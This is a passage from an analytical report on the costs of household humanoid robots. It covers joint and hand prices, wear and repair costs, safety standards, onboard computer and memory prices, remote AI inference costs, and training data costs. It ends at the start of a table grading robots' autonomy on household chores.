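| Two hands | $9,500 | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| Sensors | $8,250 | 83% | 91% | 96% |
| Frame | $4,125 | 83% | 91% | 96% |
| 28 joints | $14,000 | 77% | 89% | 94% |
| Battery | $300 | none | none | none |

The order of the middle rows means little, since joints that cost $1,000 each would have to become 89% cheaper even for the $20,000 robot. The hands stay near the top, although the recent price war may already have brought their price halfway to the first target. The figure for sensors may include those in the hands, so some costs are probably counted twice. In a $5,000 robot, the battery could stay at its present price, but it would take up an eighth of the parts budget. Jiang's estimate for the onboard computer is more than that entire budget.

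To get to a $10,000 robot, makers would have to save the most on the joints, $12,400, compared with about $9,000 on the hands and $7,500 on the sensors. The joints are also the hardest to replace with cheaper parts. A maker can replace fingers with grippers, force sensors with cameras and machined metal with moulded plastic, but a robot that moves things around a house needs strong arm joints.

At a learning rate of 20%, cumulative output would have to double almost ten times, an 850-fold increase, for a joint to fall from $500 to $57. Roland Berger likewise says that critical parts such as actuators need to become 50 to 90% cheaper.

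Light joints appear to be near those prices already, judging by Unitree's R1, which starts at about $3,950 in China. If Unitree earns its recent average gross margin of about 51% on the R1, spends 80% of the production cost on materials, and spends half the materials cost on twenty joints, each joint costs it about $40. If it sold the R1 at cost, each joint would still cost it only about $80. But these joints move a small robot that carries almost nothing, and it is unclear how much more a maker has to pay for a joint that can lift a laundry basket every day for years.

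Makers can lower the body's cost immediately by using fewer joints. Under the same assumptions, a maker selling a robot at Isaac 1's price of $7,999 could spend about $1,660 on joints and hands together. That is about $80 for each of Isaac 1's 21 joints, compared with $21 for each actuator if the robot had 78, as an Optimus does.

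## How long the body lasts and what upkeep costs

A cheap robot can cost more per month than an expensive one if it wears out sooner. A $10,000 robot that lasts two years costs $417 a month, while a $20,000 robot that lasts five years costs $333. The cheaper robot would have to last two and a half years to match that.

Benjie Holson made a similar point about businesses in an older calculation for his newsletter, General Robots. He imagined a company that pays $60,000 for a humanoid and uses it for three years, at a cost of $20,000 a year. Servicing and lost work add $4,000 a year. If the robot lasted six years instead, the company would save $10,000 a year, compared with at most $4,000 if it never broke down.

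### What wears out

Gears and bearings wear out mainly through fatigue. A gear tooth bends slightly each time it takes a load, and after enough repetitions small cracks form and grow. Heavy loads do much more damage than light ones. For ball bearings, engineers use the formula

*L* = (*C*/*P*)³ × 1 million turns

where *P* is the load, *L* is the number of turns that 90% of bearings survive, and *C* is the load at which 90% survive a million turns. Doubling the load cuts the bearing's life to an eighth. A shoulder joint that mostly lifts socks should therefore far outlast one that lifts full laundry baskets. A fall is worse than either, because the sudden force can chip a tooth or dent a bearing, and the damaged surface then wears faster.

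Bending damages cables and tendons. The outside of a wire stretches as it goes round a curve, and halving the radius of the curve doubles the stretch. In *Optimus hardware designed to be very low maintenance*, a post on a hobbyists' forum, Chris describes a Tesla patent for a rounded surface between the finger links to keep the cables from kinking. Chris calls snapped cables the most common failure in robotics but gives no data. Tesla may have dropped this design when it replaced the robot's hand.

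Robot fingertips have to be soft, so they wear quickly. Musk pointed out in October 2026 that they can't heal the way human skin does. Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, says in Instrumental's *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need for Manufacturing?* that the more dexterous a hand has to be, the harder it is to make it robust and easy to service.

More joints also mean more frequent breakdowns. If all the joints fail at the same average rate, then

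hours between robot failures = hours between failures of one joint ÷ number of joints

Holson assumes that a robot needs service every six months, or about every 1,250 hours if it works six eight-hour shifts a week. For a robot to go that long between joint failures, each joint would have to average about 26,000 hours between failures in Isaac 1, which has 21 joints, and about 97,000 hours in an Optimus, which has 78 actuators.

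Batteries lose capacity with each charge and with age. If NEO's battery, which runs for four hours per charge, can take 1,000 full charges, it would last about five and a half years at two hours of work a day, but less than seven months at twenty. Holson very roughly estimates that a humanoid uses 500 watts to move around and a wheeled robot uses 50, so a wheeled robot should need fewer charges. A new battery should be one of the smaller upkeep costs if the pack in an Optimus really costs only $300.

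### How long robots have lasted so far

Musk said on Tesla's October earnings call that the company still had to make sure Optimus didn't wear out after a month of use, as Lambert reports. He gave no measured lifetime and didn't define a month of use. A month of nonstop work would be about 720 hours, or a year of housework at two hours a day. A month of Holson's six shifts a week would be about 200 hours, or a little over three months of housework at the same rate.

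Tesla was more positive in its quarterly report, where it said it had built its first humanoids of mass-production quality, according to 易 (2026) in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* ("Optimus enters production, but Musk cools expectations"). But a robot can pass every factory test and still wear out early. Lambert reports that the version Tesla plans to sell must meet stricter durability standards than the robots it was making in September.

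BMW decided to use Figure 03 after a factory pilot with the previous model. *Humanoids won’t scale on factory floors until costs drop* (Edwards, 2026) calls that pilot successful. BMW's decision suggests that breakdowns were tolerable, but it doesn't show how many years a robot can work.

Humanoids are too new for anyone to have seen many of them grow old. Unitree sold only 415 before 2025, about 3% of those it had sold or shipped by mid-2026. A five-year life is therefore an assumption for almost every humanoid in existence. Published estimates of the cost of robot labour assume very different working lives:

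| Estimate | Assumed use | Total hours | Equivalent at two hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holson | 48 hours a week for 3 years | 7,500 | 10 years |
| RethinkX, early humanoids | 7,000 hours a year for 3 years | 21,000 | 29 years |
| Todd | Nonstop for 3 years | 26,000 | 36 years |
| RethinkX, $10,000 robot | 22 hours a day for 5 years | 40,000 | 55 years |

The table suggests that a body tough enough for Todd's nonstop work would hardly wear out from use in a home, though any household robot would fail from age long before 55 years. Holson gives the most cautious estimate, three years, which he thinks is low for the long term but reasonable for the first few generations of robots.

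Even Holson's 7,500 hours is as long as many cars run. A car driven 15,000 miles a year at an average of 30 miles an hour runs for 500 hours a year, so it takes 15 years to reach 7,500. A household robot working two hours a day would run for 730 hours a year, nearly 50% more than the car, and would have many more moving joints.

Ten years of use at two hours a day is 7,300 hours. Manufacturers can test a joint for that much wear in ten months by running it continuously on a test rig. Such a test would reveal worn gears and broken cables, but not the effects of age, pet hair or a fall down the stairs.

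### What repairs would cost a household

Two estimates of yearly upkeep are far apart as a share of the robot's price but closer in dollars. Todd allows 33% of the purchase price each year, or about $3,300 for a $10,000 robot. Holson assumes two services a year at about $2,000 each, but half of that total is revenue the company loses while the robot is away. A household would lose a week of housework instead of revenue, so it would pay about $2,000 a year, or about 3% of the price of Holson's $60,000 robot.

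Both men were thinking of robots that work many more hours than a household robot would. Holson adds that a robot probably needs service more often if it runs more hours a day. The table applies their figures to a $10,000 household robot, first with the full yearly bill and then with the bill reduced in proportion to its shorter hours.

| Source | Upkeep per hour of work | Monthly cost, full yearly bill | Monthly cost at two hours a day |
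|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | $0.38 | $278 | $23 |
| Holson, without lost revenue | $0.80 | $167 | $49 |

The last column is probably closer to the truth, but it is too low for a new kind of machine. Some maintenance depends on age, and children and pets may cause damage that a warehouse robot wouldn't face. Holson's $1,000 repair estimate also leaves out spare parts. It includes $300 for shipping each way and $300 for three hours of a technician's time, rounded up. If each repair also needed a $300 part, the monthly cost would rise from $49 to $63. An early household robot might need $50 to $100 of upkeep a month, and more if its hands fail often.

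Cars provide a rough check on Todd's figure. Suppose a $30,000 car needs $1,000 of maintenance and repairs a year, or about 3% of its price. Todd's 33% is ten times as high, but his robot runs for more than seventeen times as many hours as a car driven 500 hours a year. Relative to price, he therefore assumes that the robot needs a little over half as much upkeep per hour as the car, which is optimistic for a machine with dozens of joints.

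Repairs could become a bigger problem as robots get cheaper, because shipping and labour don't fall in price along with motors. A $1,000 repair is 5% of the price of a $20,000 robot, 20% of a $5,000 one and half the price of Todd's $2,000 robot. People often replace a washing machine or refrigerator when a repair would cost half as much as a new one. They might do the same with a $2,000 robot, which would then last only until its first serious breakdown.

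Repairing robots in the home would avoid the cost of shipping them. At Holson's rate of $100 an hour, a technician who travelled for two hours and worked for three would cost $500, compared with $900 for shipping and repair. Owners also wouldn't have to pack up a 40-kilogram Isaac 1. But a company needs many customers in one area to keep journeys that short. It could save more by designing hands and batteries that owners can replace themselves.

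The International Federation of Robotics lists high maintenance costs among the main obstacles to wider use of humanoids, along with safety standards and the lack of a strong business case, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

### Warranties, resale and makers that fail

Under a warranty, the maker pays for repairs and has to recover the cost through the price. Based on Holson's figures, a robot used two hours a day would need about $1,750 of repairs over three years. That is about 9% of the price of a NEO, which comes with a three-year warranty. On a $5,000 robot, the same repairs would cost 35% of the price, almost all of a 40% gross margin. A company selling such a robot would have to make repairs much cheaper or offer a shorter warranty.

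A good resale value, which Anderton's monthly payments depend on, could offset some of these costs. But used robots would lose value as new ones got cheaper. If the price of new robots fell by 20% a year, a model that cost $20,000 today would cost about $6,600 new in five years, and nobody would pay more than that for a used one.

A robot can also become useless if its maker goes out of business, because without software updates, remote operators or spare parts it could soon be unable to do its chores. If the chance of this were 10% each year, a robot that would otherwise last five years would have a 41% chance of losing its support before then, and its average useful life would be about 3.9 years. A $20,000 robot would then cost about $429 per month of useful life instead of $333. Subscribers face much less of this risk because they can stop paying when the service ends.

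A foreign company could also leave a country while staying in business. The American ban on new foreign models, for example, gives foreign makers less reason to keep technicians and spare parts in the United States.

### Making a strong machine safe at home

A robot arm that can lift a 10-kilogram laundry basket is dangerous around children and pets because it can press on them with the same force, about 100 newtons. Software can limit the force, but the limit has to work even if a sensor fails, which may require a second sensor or a separate safety circuit.

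A fall is harder to make safe. The energy it releases is

*E* = *m* × *g* × *h*

where *m* is the robot's mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is how far its centre of gravity drops. If the centre of gravity of a 30-kilogram robot like NEO drops 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 235 joules. A 70-kilogram robot whose centre of gravity drops 90 centimetres releases about 620. Lightweight materials, which Anderton regards as an extravagance, therefore make a humanoid safer. A low, wheeled base avoids most of the problem at less expense.

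Slow movement helps too. Halving an arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, although chores take longer. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found growing interest in robots that anticipate collisions, bodies that give way on contact, and controls that cope with falls and broken parts. Soft covers spread the force of a blow, but they wear out and need replacing.

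Safety standards have not kept pace with the robots, as Sárosi also found. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, in 2014. It covers physical contact with people and, where appropriate, hazards to domestic animals (ISO, 2014). Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, reached the formal approval stage in July 2025 but had still not been approved in June 2026.

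Even the new version may leave manufacturers unsure what counts as safe. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, objects that the update sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. Governments normally handle enforcement, so the missing limits and test methods matter more for costs. Without an agreed limit on force, for example, a company has to choose its own and persuade regulators and insurers that it is low enough.

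ISO is also drafting a standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, for robots that can fall over when they lose power, as most humanoids can. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and leaves household robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482. A company whose robot met the new requirements in a factory would still have to show separately that the robot is safe around children at home.

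China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on April 1, 2027, and are voluntary. Anhui News' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026) lists their subjects, which include perception, movement and handling objects. None is specifically about safety. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft government plan for at least 100 standards by 2028, some of them on safety.

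Certification is mostly a fixed cost, so it burdens startups most, particularly if they change the design often and have to repeat the tests. If testing a model cost $2 million, it would add $200 to the cost of each robot in a run of 10,000.

Liability insurance is a cost for every robot in use, however many the company sells. If one robot in 10,000 caused an injury each year and the average claim was $500,000, claims would cost $50 per robot a year, or about $4 a month. At one injury per 1,000 robots, they would cost about $42 a month, nearly as much as Holson's repairs. The household would pay this through its own insurance or the price of the robot. Early premiums may be higher than the claims justify, because insurers have little experience with humanoids in homes.

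## What it costs to build and run the controller

Apart from human help, the controller has three costs: training, the computer in each robot, and any inference in a data centre. Selling more robots lowers the training cost per robot, but it hardly affects the price of each computer and doesn't reduce the computing needed for an hour of housework.

### Fast movements and slow plans

Most current controllers have layers that run at very different speeds. The fastest layer adjusts the current in each motor. McKinsey says a humanoid has to coordinate 20 to 40 main actuators, often about a thousand times a second. The middle layer is usually a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The slowest layer is a larger language model that divides a chore into steps and checks whether each step worked.

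The middle layer can be fairly small, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Physical Intelligence's π0 combines an image network with 400 million parameters, a language model with 2 billion and a movement network with 300 million, according to *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026).

*LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks for robot arms, shows how the layers work together. One of its simulated arms runs π0.5, the successor to π0, which has 3.35 billion parameters. The network issues 15 commands at a time, enough for one second of movement. The arm carries out eight of them, then the network issues another 15 based on new images. A planning system called VoLo checks progress every ten seconds, using one of Google's Gemini models in a data centre, and makes a new plan when a step fails.

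π0.5 on its own completed every one-step task, but only 47% of two-step tasks and 6% of ten-step tasks. Adding VoLo raised the overall success rate from 20% to 29%. Better planning therefore helps, but it can't make up for frequent mistakes by the fast network.

Lost connections are the main reason to keep the fast layers on board. If π0.5 ran remotely and the connection failed just as the arm was due for new commands, it would have seven left, enough for less than half a second. The arm would then have to stop, perhaps while holding a full glass. A two-legged robot can't just stop, because it has to keep balancing. The planner can tolerate much more delay. If it checks progress every ten seconds, an extra second does little harm, and during a longer failure the robot can finish its current step and wait.

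The average delay matters less than its unpredictability. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) compares running a robot-navigation model on a remote server with running it on an onboard Nvidia computer. The server took 196 milliseconds to respond on average, including network time, and the onboard computer took 204. But the server's delay varied more and occasionally jumped. A robot moving at one metre a second covers 20 centimetres in 200 milliseconds, but it would cover a metre if the delay jumped to a full second, which could cause a collision.

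Running the model on board drains the battery, though. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) cites research in which onboard computing shortened a robot's working time by up to about 45%. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor robot computer can draw up to 130 watts. Based on Holson's rough estimates of the power robots need to move, a Thor running at that limit would shorten a humanoid's working time by about a fifth and a wheeled robot's by nearly three-quarters. Running it at 130 watts for two hours a day would use about 8 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month, which costs less than $2 in most of the United States.

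A server in the same building is a possible compromise. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* found that a nearby server with a powerful graphics processor (GPU) could respond about three times as fast as a Thor on the robot, even over Wi-Fi. The Nori A3 already runs its larger models on a separate computer. But a household would have to buy the server, and the robot would still stop working in rooms with a poor signal.

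### The onboard computer

Jiang Lei estimates that the computer accounts for 20 to 30% of a robot's cost, according to 辰聪, which is twice McKinsey's estimate of 10 to 15%. The dollar amounts are nearly the same, however, at the low end of McKinsey's cost range. Jiang's estimate is 20,000 to 30,000 yuan, or about $2,900 to $4,400. McKinsey says the parts of a typical humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000, and 10 to 15% of the lower figure is $3,000 to $4,500. The computer's share is larger in Jiang's robot because the rest of that robot is cheaper. If bodies keep getting cheaper and computers don't, the share will grow.

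Robot computers became much more expensive in 2026. Most humanoid makers buy modules from Nvidia's Jetson series, and Notebookcheck reports that Nvidia raised prices across the whole series without explanation. The table shows how much the new prices would add to a robot's selling price, in total and per month over five years, if the maker keeps a 40% gross margin.

| Computer | Old price | New price | Added to selling price | Per month over five years |
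|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson T5000 module | $2,999 | $4,999 | $8,332 | $139 |
| Jetson T4000 module | $1,999 | $2,999 | $4,998 | $83 |
| Orin Nano Super developer kit | $249 | $399 | $665 | $11 |

The module prices are for orders of at least a thousand, and very large customers may pay less. At the listed prices, the T5000 now costs more than the $4,800 that the maker of a $10,000 robot can spend on all its parts, and the T4000 would take up more than 60% of that budget. Either module alone would exceed the $2,400 parts budget of a $5,000 robot.

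The most likely cause is the price of memory. Jetson Thor has 128 gigabytes of it, and AI data centres are buying much of the world's supply. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will account for 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia accelerates end-of-life for some Jetson AI processors due to memory shortages* reports that Nvidia is also retiring some older modules early because the type of memory they use has become harder to get.

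The exact rise in memory prices is harder to determine. TrendForce forecast that contract prices for DRAM, the working memory in computers, would rise by 13 to 18% in the third quarter, according to TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026). It expected conventional DRAM prices to rise by another 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Together, these forecasts imply a rise of 24 to 36% in half a year.

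Press reports that TrendForce collected suggest much larger increases in DRAM contract prices. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) gives the reported increases as about 80% in the second quarter, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth, which would triple the price in nine months. The two sets of figures may cover different products and contracts.

Prices probably won't fall soon. In November TrendForce forecast further rises in every quarter of 2027 except possibly the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Its quarterly ranges imply a rise of 8 to 31% over the year. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027.

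Robot makers have little influence over memory prices because their orders are so small. If companies build 65,000 humanoids in 2026 and put a $5,000 module in each, they will spend $325 million on modules. Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) puts the memory industry's DRAM revenue at more than $192 billion in the third quarter alone. A tenfold increase in robot production should make gearboxes much cheaper, but it would barely affect the price of memory.

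Makers can, however, use less memory. A network needs roughly

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The 3.35 billion parameters of π0.5 take up 6.7 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's new entry-level Thor module, the T2000, has 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Connect Tech, which sells equipment for these modules. The rest can hold images and intermediate results, so a robot with a small movement network and a remote planner may not need an expensive module.

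A small module would also have to be fast enough. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) timed several VLAs on robot computers and found that the number of parameters explained at most 15% of the variation in delay. The number of rounds of calculation a network used to refine each movement mattered more. Engineers may therefore be able to speed up a controller by cutting rounds, without buying a better computer.

Competition might lower prices too. After Nvidia raised its prices, robot developers discussed chips from AMD, Intel and Qualcomm in the forum thread *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%*, though the developer who started it thought Jetson had the most mature software. McKinsey notes that Qualcomm has launched a processor for humanoids and is working with Figure, and that Tesla has adapted its car computer for Optimus. But all these computers need memory, so switching suppliers avoids only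 part of the increase.

### What remote inference costs per hour

Companies that offer large models charge by the token. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 at the start of 2023 to less than $0.50 at the start of 2026, or about fourfold a year. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen faster, since many cheap models now outperform the expensive ones of 2023. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites an estimate of about tenfold a year for this decline.

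Buyers may spend much of this saving on better models. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji et al., 2026) tested general-purpose AI models by having them control robot arms directly, without training the models on robot data. In simulation, Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 succeeded in 52% of attempts, compared with 35% for the older Opus 4.5, which costs 50 times as much per token. The larger Opus 5.5 succeeded in 83%, but it costs only 20% less per token than Opus 4.5.

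A household could therefore get the performance of Opus 4.5 for a tiny fraction of the old price. But few households would want a robot with that performance, because it fails two times out of three. Most would probably prefer the best model available, and its price per token has fallen much less.

Buyers can also pay for more reasoning. When Bagherieh and colleagues let Opus 5.5 reason more before acting, its success rate rose by 14.6 percentage points and its cost rose by about $0.90 per attempt. With more reasoning, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gained only 2.3 points for an extra $1.30 per attempt, because it already did well with less reasoning.

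These experiments allow a rough comparison with the $10 an hour that Todd assumed for AI in early 2025. With Opus 5.5, a simulated attempt cost $1.39 on average. On real robots, the same system took an average of 280 seconds to complete a task successfully. Combining the two gives

hourly cost = $1.39 × 3,600 ÷ 280 ≈ $18

The tasks in simulation differed from those on the real robots, so the true figure could easily be half or twice as much. Still, robot control at this level has probably not become much cheaper than Todd's starting point. In an hour the robot would complete about 13 short tasks, such as putting a cube and a banana in a bowl, and would spend three-quarters of that time waiting for the model.

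The cost hasn't fallen with token prices because robots now use far more tokens than Todd allowed for. He assumed 180,000 an hour, but in *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol used 2.33 million in a single attempt, about 13 times his hourly figure. The model rereads much of the earlier exchange at every step, so long tasks become expensive. A low token price doesn't guarantee a low bill either. China's DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is cheaper per token than GPT-6.1-Sol but wrote about 19 times as much per call. Learning 50 tasks and making 1,000 further attempts cost $739 with DeepSeek and $1,911 with GPT-6.1-Sol, but only $308 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna.

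How work is divided between the large model and the robot affects the cost much more. The table shows the cost per attempt in several systems, and what a household would pay for 1,200 attempts a month, or 40 a day.

| Role of the large model | Cost per attempt | 1,200 attempts a month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses every small step | $36.40 | $43,680 | Bagherieh and colleagues |
| Chooses every action | $4.02 | $4,824 | *LADDER* |
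| Writes code for whole movements | $1.39 | $1,668 | Bagherieh and colleagues |
| Plans and checks, while a small network moves the arm | $0.17 | $204 | *LADDER* |

The attempts differ in length and difficulty, so only large differences in cost are meaningful. VoLo was the cheapest system, but it failed at most of the long tasks described above, so its price measures the cost of a planner and not the cost of getting the chores done. In *CLARO* (2026), another system that uses a remote planner to pick objects out of clutter cost $0.13 per attempt.

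Consulting the large model less often can also save money without making the robot worse. In a test in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a language model reviewed a VLA's actions. Reviewing every fourth action instead of every one cut token use from 7.66 million to 2.80 million and raised the success rate. Bagherieh and colleagues found that a robot with notes from earlier attempts needed about 35% fewer calls to the model.

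A robot could stop using the large model for familiar tasks. Yoo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play*, had one AI agent write a program for the robot while another invented situations in which it would fail. Once the program was good enough, they froze it, and the robot could run it repeatedly without calling the language model. With this method, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 produced better programs for $7.62 per task than the more powerful Fable 5.2 did by itself for $22.82. On a real robot arm, the programs succeeded in 74 of 80 trials across four new tasks.

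At $1.39 per attempt, a $7.62 program would pay for itself on the sixth use. This suits a robot that clears the same table every evening. But the evidence comes from simple picking and placing, and a program that works on a laboratory table may still need the large model in a cluttered kitchen.

The middle layer could also run in a data centre if the connection were good enough. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) prices one of Nvidia's powerful B200 GPUs at $3 an hour. Using one for two hours a day would cost $180 a month. *Analysis of Multi-Client Inference Techniques for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that a GPU running a VLA sits idle more than 80% of the time while the robot carries out its commands. Five robots could in principle share the GPU, at $36 a month each. That is far less than the $139 a month for a T5000 module, though sharing would be harder if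 every household used its robot at the same time, such as after dinner.

The $18 hourly cost may soon be out of date. If the cost of the same performance keeps falling tenfold a year, it will be $1.80 an hour after one year and 18 cents after two. If it falls fourfold a year, it will be $4.50 after one year and about $1.10 after two. Two hours of work a day costs about $1,070 a month at $18 an hour and about $11 at 18 cents. At the lower price, a household could afford constant use of a model as good as today's best, though its robot might need a better one to work without supervision.

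### What an hour of training data costs

Computing is a fairly small part of the cost of training a VLA of today's size. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* reports that the initial training of one open model for robot control took about seven days on 128 Nvidia H200 GPUs, or roughly 21,500 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $65,000. Companies also pay for failed experiments, larger models and researchers' salaries, but they may spend much more on data.

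Developers traditionally collect robot data by recording a robot's images and movements while a person operates it remotely. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an hour of usable recordings costs $290 in North America for labour alone, with a plausible range of $190 to $520. They made the estimate with help from an AI model and based it partly on their own data collection. An attempt took 36 to 65 seconds of an operator's time, including putting the objects back, and produced only 11 to 28 seconds of data. In China, a company quoted them $117 an hour for the full service.

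Wearable recorders and hand-held grippers should be cheaper because they don't need a robot. Zhang and colleagues note that these methods still need a person, a device and a real scene, but they don't estimate the cost. At the $20 hourly wage used earlier for Goldberg's data gap, an hour of recording would cost at least that much in pay, plus the cost of the equipment and of checking the recordings. It might cost less if people wore the devices during jobs they were already paid to do.

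Internet video costs almost nothing to collect, but it doesn't record which commands a robot should send to its motors. To try to address this, 1X (2026) trained a model on internet video and then on a smaller amount of robot data. The model generates a video of what NEO should do next, and a second network translates the video into movements. 1X says this approach makes it less dependent on data from human operators. It showed NEO doing several unfamiliar tasks, but published no success rates or costs with the announcement.

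The table shows what half a million hours would cost, about as much as Generalist had collected by April 2026.

| Method | Cost per hour | Half a million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operation, North America | $290, labour only | $145 million |
| Remote operation, China | $117 | $59 million |
| Simulation with generated video | $81 after the first hour of each task | $41 million |
| Wearable devices | $20, pay only | $10 million |

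An hour of data from one method isn't necessarily as useful as an hour from another. Remote operation records movements the robot made, whereas a camera worn by a person records arms and hands that differ from the robot's. A robot would also learn less from half a million hours of a few simulated tasks than from the same number of hours in thousands of homes.

Simulated images used to look too artificial to be very useful. Zhang and colleagues' system, DataFarm, addresses this with a video generator. An AI agent uses one recording of the real robot to rebuild the scene in a simulator, then writes a program that performs the task. The simulator runs the program from many starting positions, and the video generator makes the results look like camera footage without changing the movements. Separate agents reject faulty recordings.

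Preparing a task costs about $26, and each further recording costs $0.80. The average cost per recording is therefore

*c*(*N*) = $26 ÷ *N* + $0.80

where *N* is the number of recordings. It falls to $1.06 for 100 recordings and $0.83 for 1,000. The first hour of data costs $107 on average, slightly less than the Chinese quote.

With 100 recordings per task, real robots trained on DataFarm's data succeeded in 93 of 100 trials, compared with 84 for robots trained on data from remote operation. With an unfamiliar tablecloth and coloured light, the successes fell to 87 and 46. This is good evidence that simulated data can replace human demonstrations for some tasks, including folding a towel. But Zhang and colleagues tested only five tasks on one type of robot, and the method needs a simulator that can reproduce how the objects behave.

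In another experiment, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, measured how soon automation pays off using Kuafu, a system in which an AI agent writes a precise description of a task and tests it in simulation. Kuafu then trains a controller to do the task and records its successful attempts. Preparing a controller cost $2.47 to $13.02 in GPU rental. Once the controller was ready, Kuafu produced more than ten times as much successful data per hour as a person.

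Kuafu became cheaper than human demonstration after an average of 35 demonstrations, ranging from 16 to 57 depending on the task. Wang and colleagues assumed that the person earned the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour and that a GPU cost $0.51 an hour. At $40 an hour, the wage Zhang and colleagues assume for robot operators, Kuafu would break even after about six demonstrations. Developers often want hundreds of demonstrations of a task, which is well past the break-even point at either wage.

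The result covers only nine tabletop tasks, though, and the people giving demonstrations were also controlling a simulated robot. Kuafu can't handle moving obstacles or sudden disturbances, which are common in a home with children. When Wang and colleagues trained real robots on its data for six of the tasks, the robots succeeded in only 34% of 106 trials. Kuafu therefore makes demonstrations cheap, but a company can't tell from its break-even point how much it must spend to get a reliable robot.

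### Spreading the cost over a fleet

A company that spends $1 billion on developing a controller has to recover it from the robots it sells.

| Robots sold | Development cost per robot | Per month over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $167 |
| 1 million | $1,000 | $17 |
| 10 million | $100 | $1.67 |

Development alone would cost half the price of a NEO per robot if the company sold 100,000 robots, but a household would hardly notice the cost if it sold ten million. Only a company that expects to sell millions of robots, or has investors who will wait for a return, can therefore afford such a large budget.

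At a 40% gross margin, the company would need to sell 125,000 robots at $20,000 each, or 500,000 at $5,000, to recover $1 billion, even if it spent nothing on marketing or support. The lower price could still recover the money sooner, since far more people say they would pay $5,000 than $20,000.

A billion dollars would also buy about 390 years of remote operation at $290 an hour, or about 1,400 years of simulated recordings at $81 an hour. One large company could therefore afford the data if a few hundred years were enough, but even a company with millions of customers would struggle to pay for Goldberg's 100,000 years with these methods if robots really needed that much.

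However, development may be a recurring cost. A company that spends another $1 billion every year to keep up with its rivals has to recover that sum from each year's sales. Firms can reduce the cost per robot by licensing a shared model or by selling robots to factories as well as homes. Both are easier when skills transfer between different robot bodies.

A small robot maker might avoid most of the training cost by renting a general-purpose model, because the AI company has spread the development cost over many customers. In the real-world trials by Bagherieh and colleagues, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts, compared with 30 for π0.5, a model trained specifically to control robots. But renting replaces a fixed cost with an hourly one. At $18 an hour for two hours a day, rental would exceed $10,000 per robot in less than ten months. At a tenth of that price, it would take almost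 eight years, and many household robots may not last that long.

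## How much a home robot can do without human help

Whenever a robot fails at a chore, somebody has to put things right. If a remote operator does it, the maker pays the wages and has to recover them from its customers. If the owner does it, the robot saves less time, and saved time is most of what the household is paying for. The average saving is

minutes saved per chore = *p* × *m* − (1 − *p*) × *r*

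where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed and *m* is how many minutes the chore would take the owner. After a failure, the owner spends *r* minutes clearing up and then does the chore by hand. Suppose a robot attempts 100 ten-minute chores a month, each failure takes five minutes to clear up, and the owner's time is worth $19 an hour.

| Success rate | Minutes saved per chore | Value of 100 chores |
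|---|---|---|
| 52% | 2.8 | $89 |
| 90% | 8.5 | $269 |
| 99% | 9.9 | $312 |

Physical Intelligence's robots averaged a 52% success rate on Holson's Olympic tasks, which are among the hardest anyone has demonstrated. Raising that rate to 99% would be worth $223 a month to this household, while halving the price of a $20,000 robot that lasts five years would save it only $167 a month. The table overstates the robot's value by assuming that the owner can leave it alone, since a robot that someone has to watch saves almost no time.

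### Epoch AI's grades for six chores

The most systematic survey of what robots can do alone comes from the two Epoch AI researchers who also estimated humanoid production. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, graded 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each task they took whichever robot did it best, whatever its shape, and looked at its reliability, speed, cost and transfer, meaning whether it could cope with new objects and places. They left out robots that follow a script or that a person steers. Their five grades are:

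- **Early research stage:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- **Significant limits in lab:** individual skills work, but under severe constraints.
- **Validated in lab:** robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world, in a few places or roles.
- **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially and have proved their economic value.

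No household chore got beyond the middle grade.

| Chore | Grade, February 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
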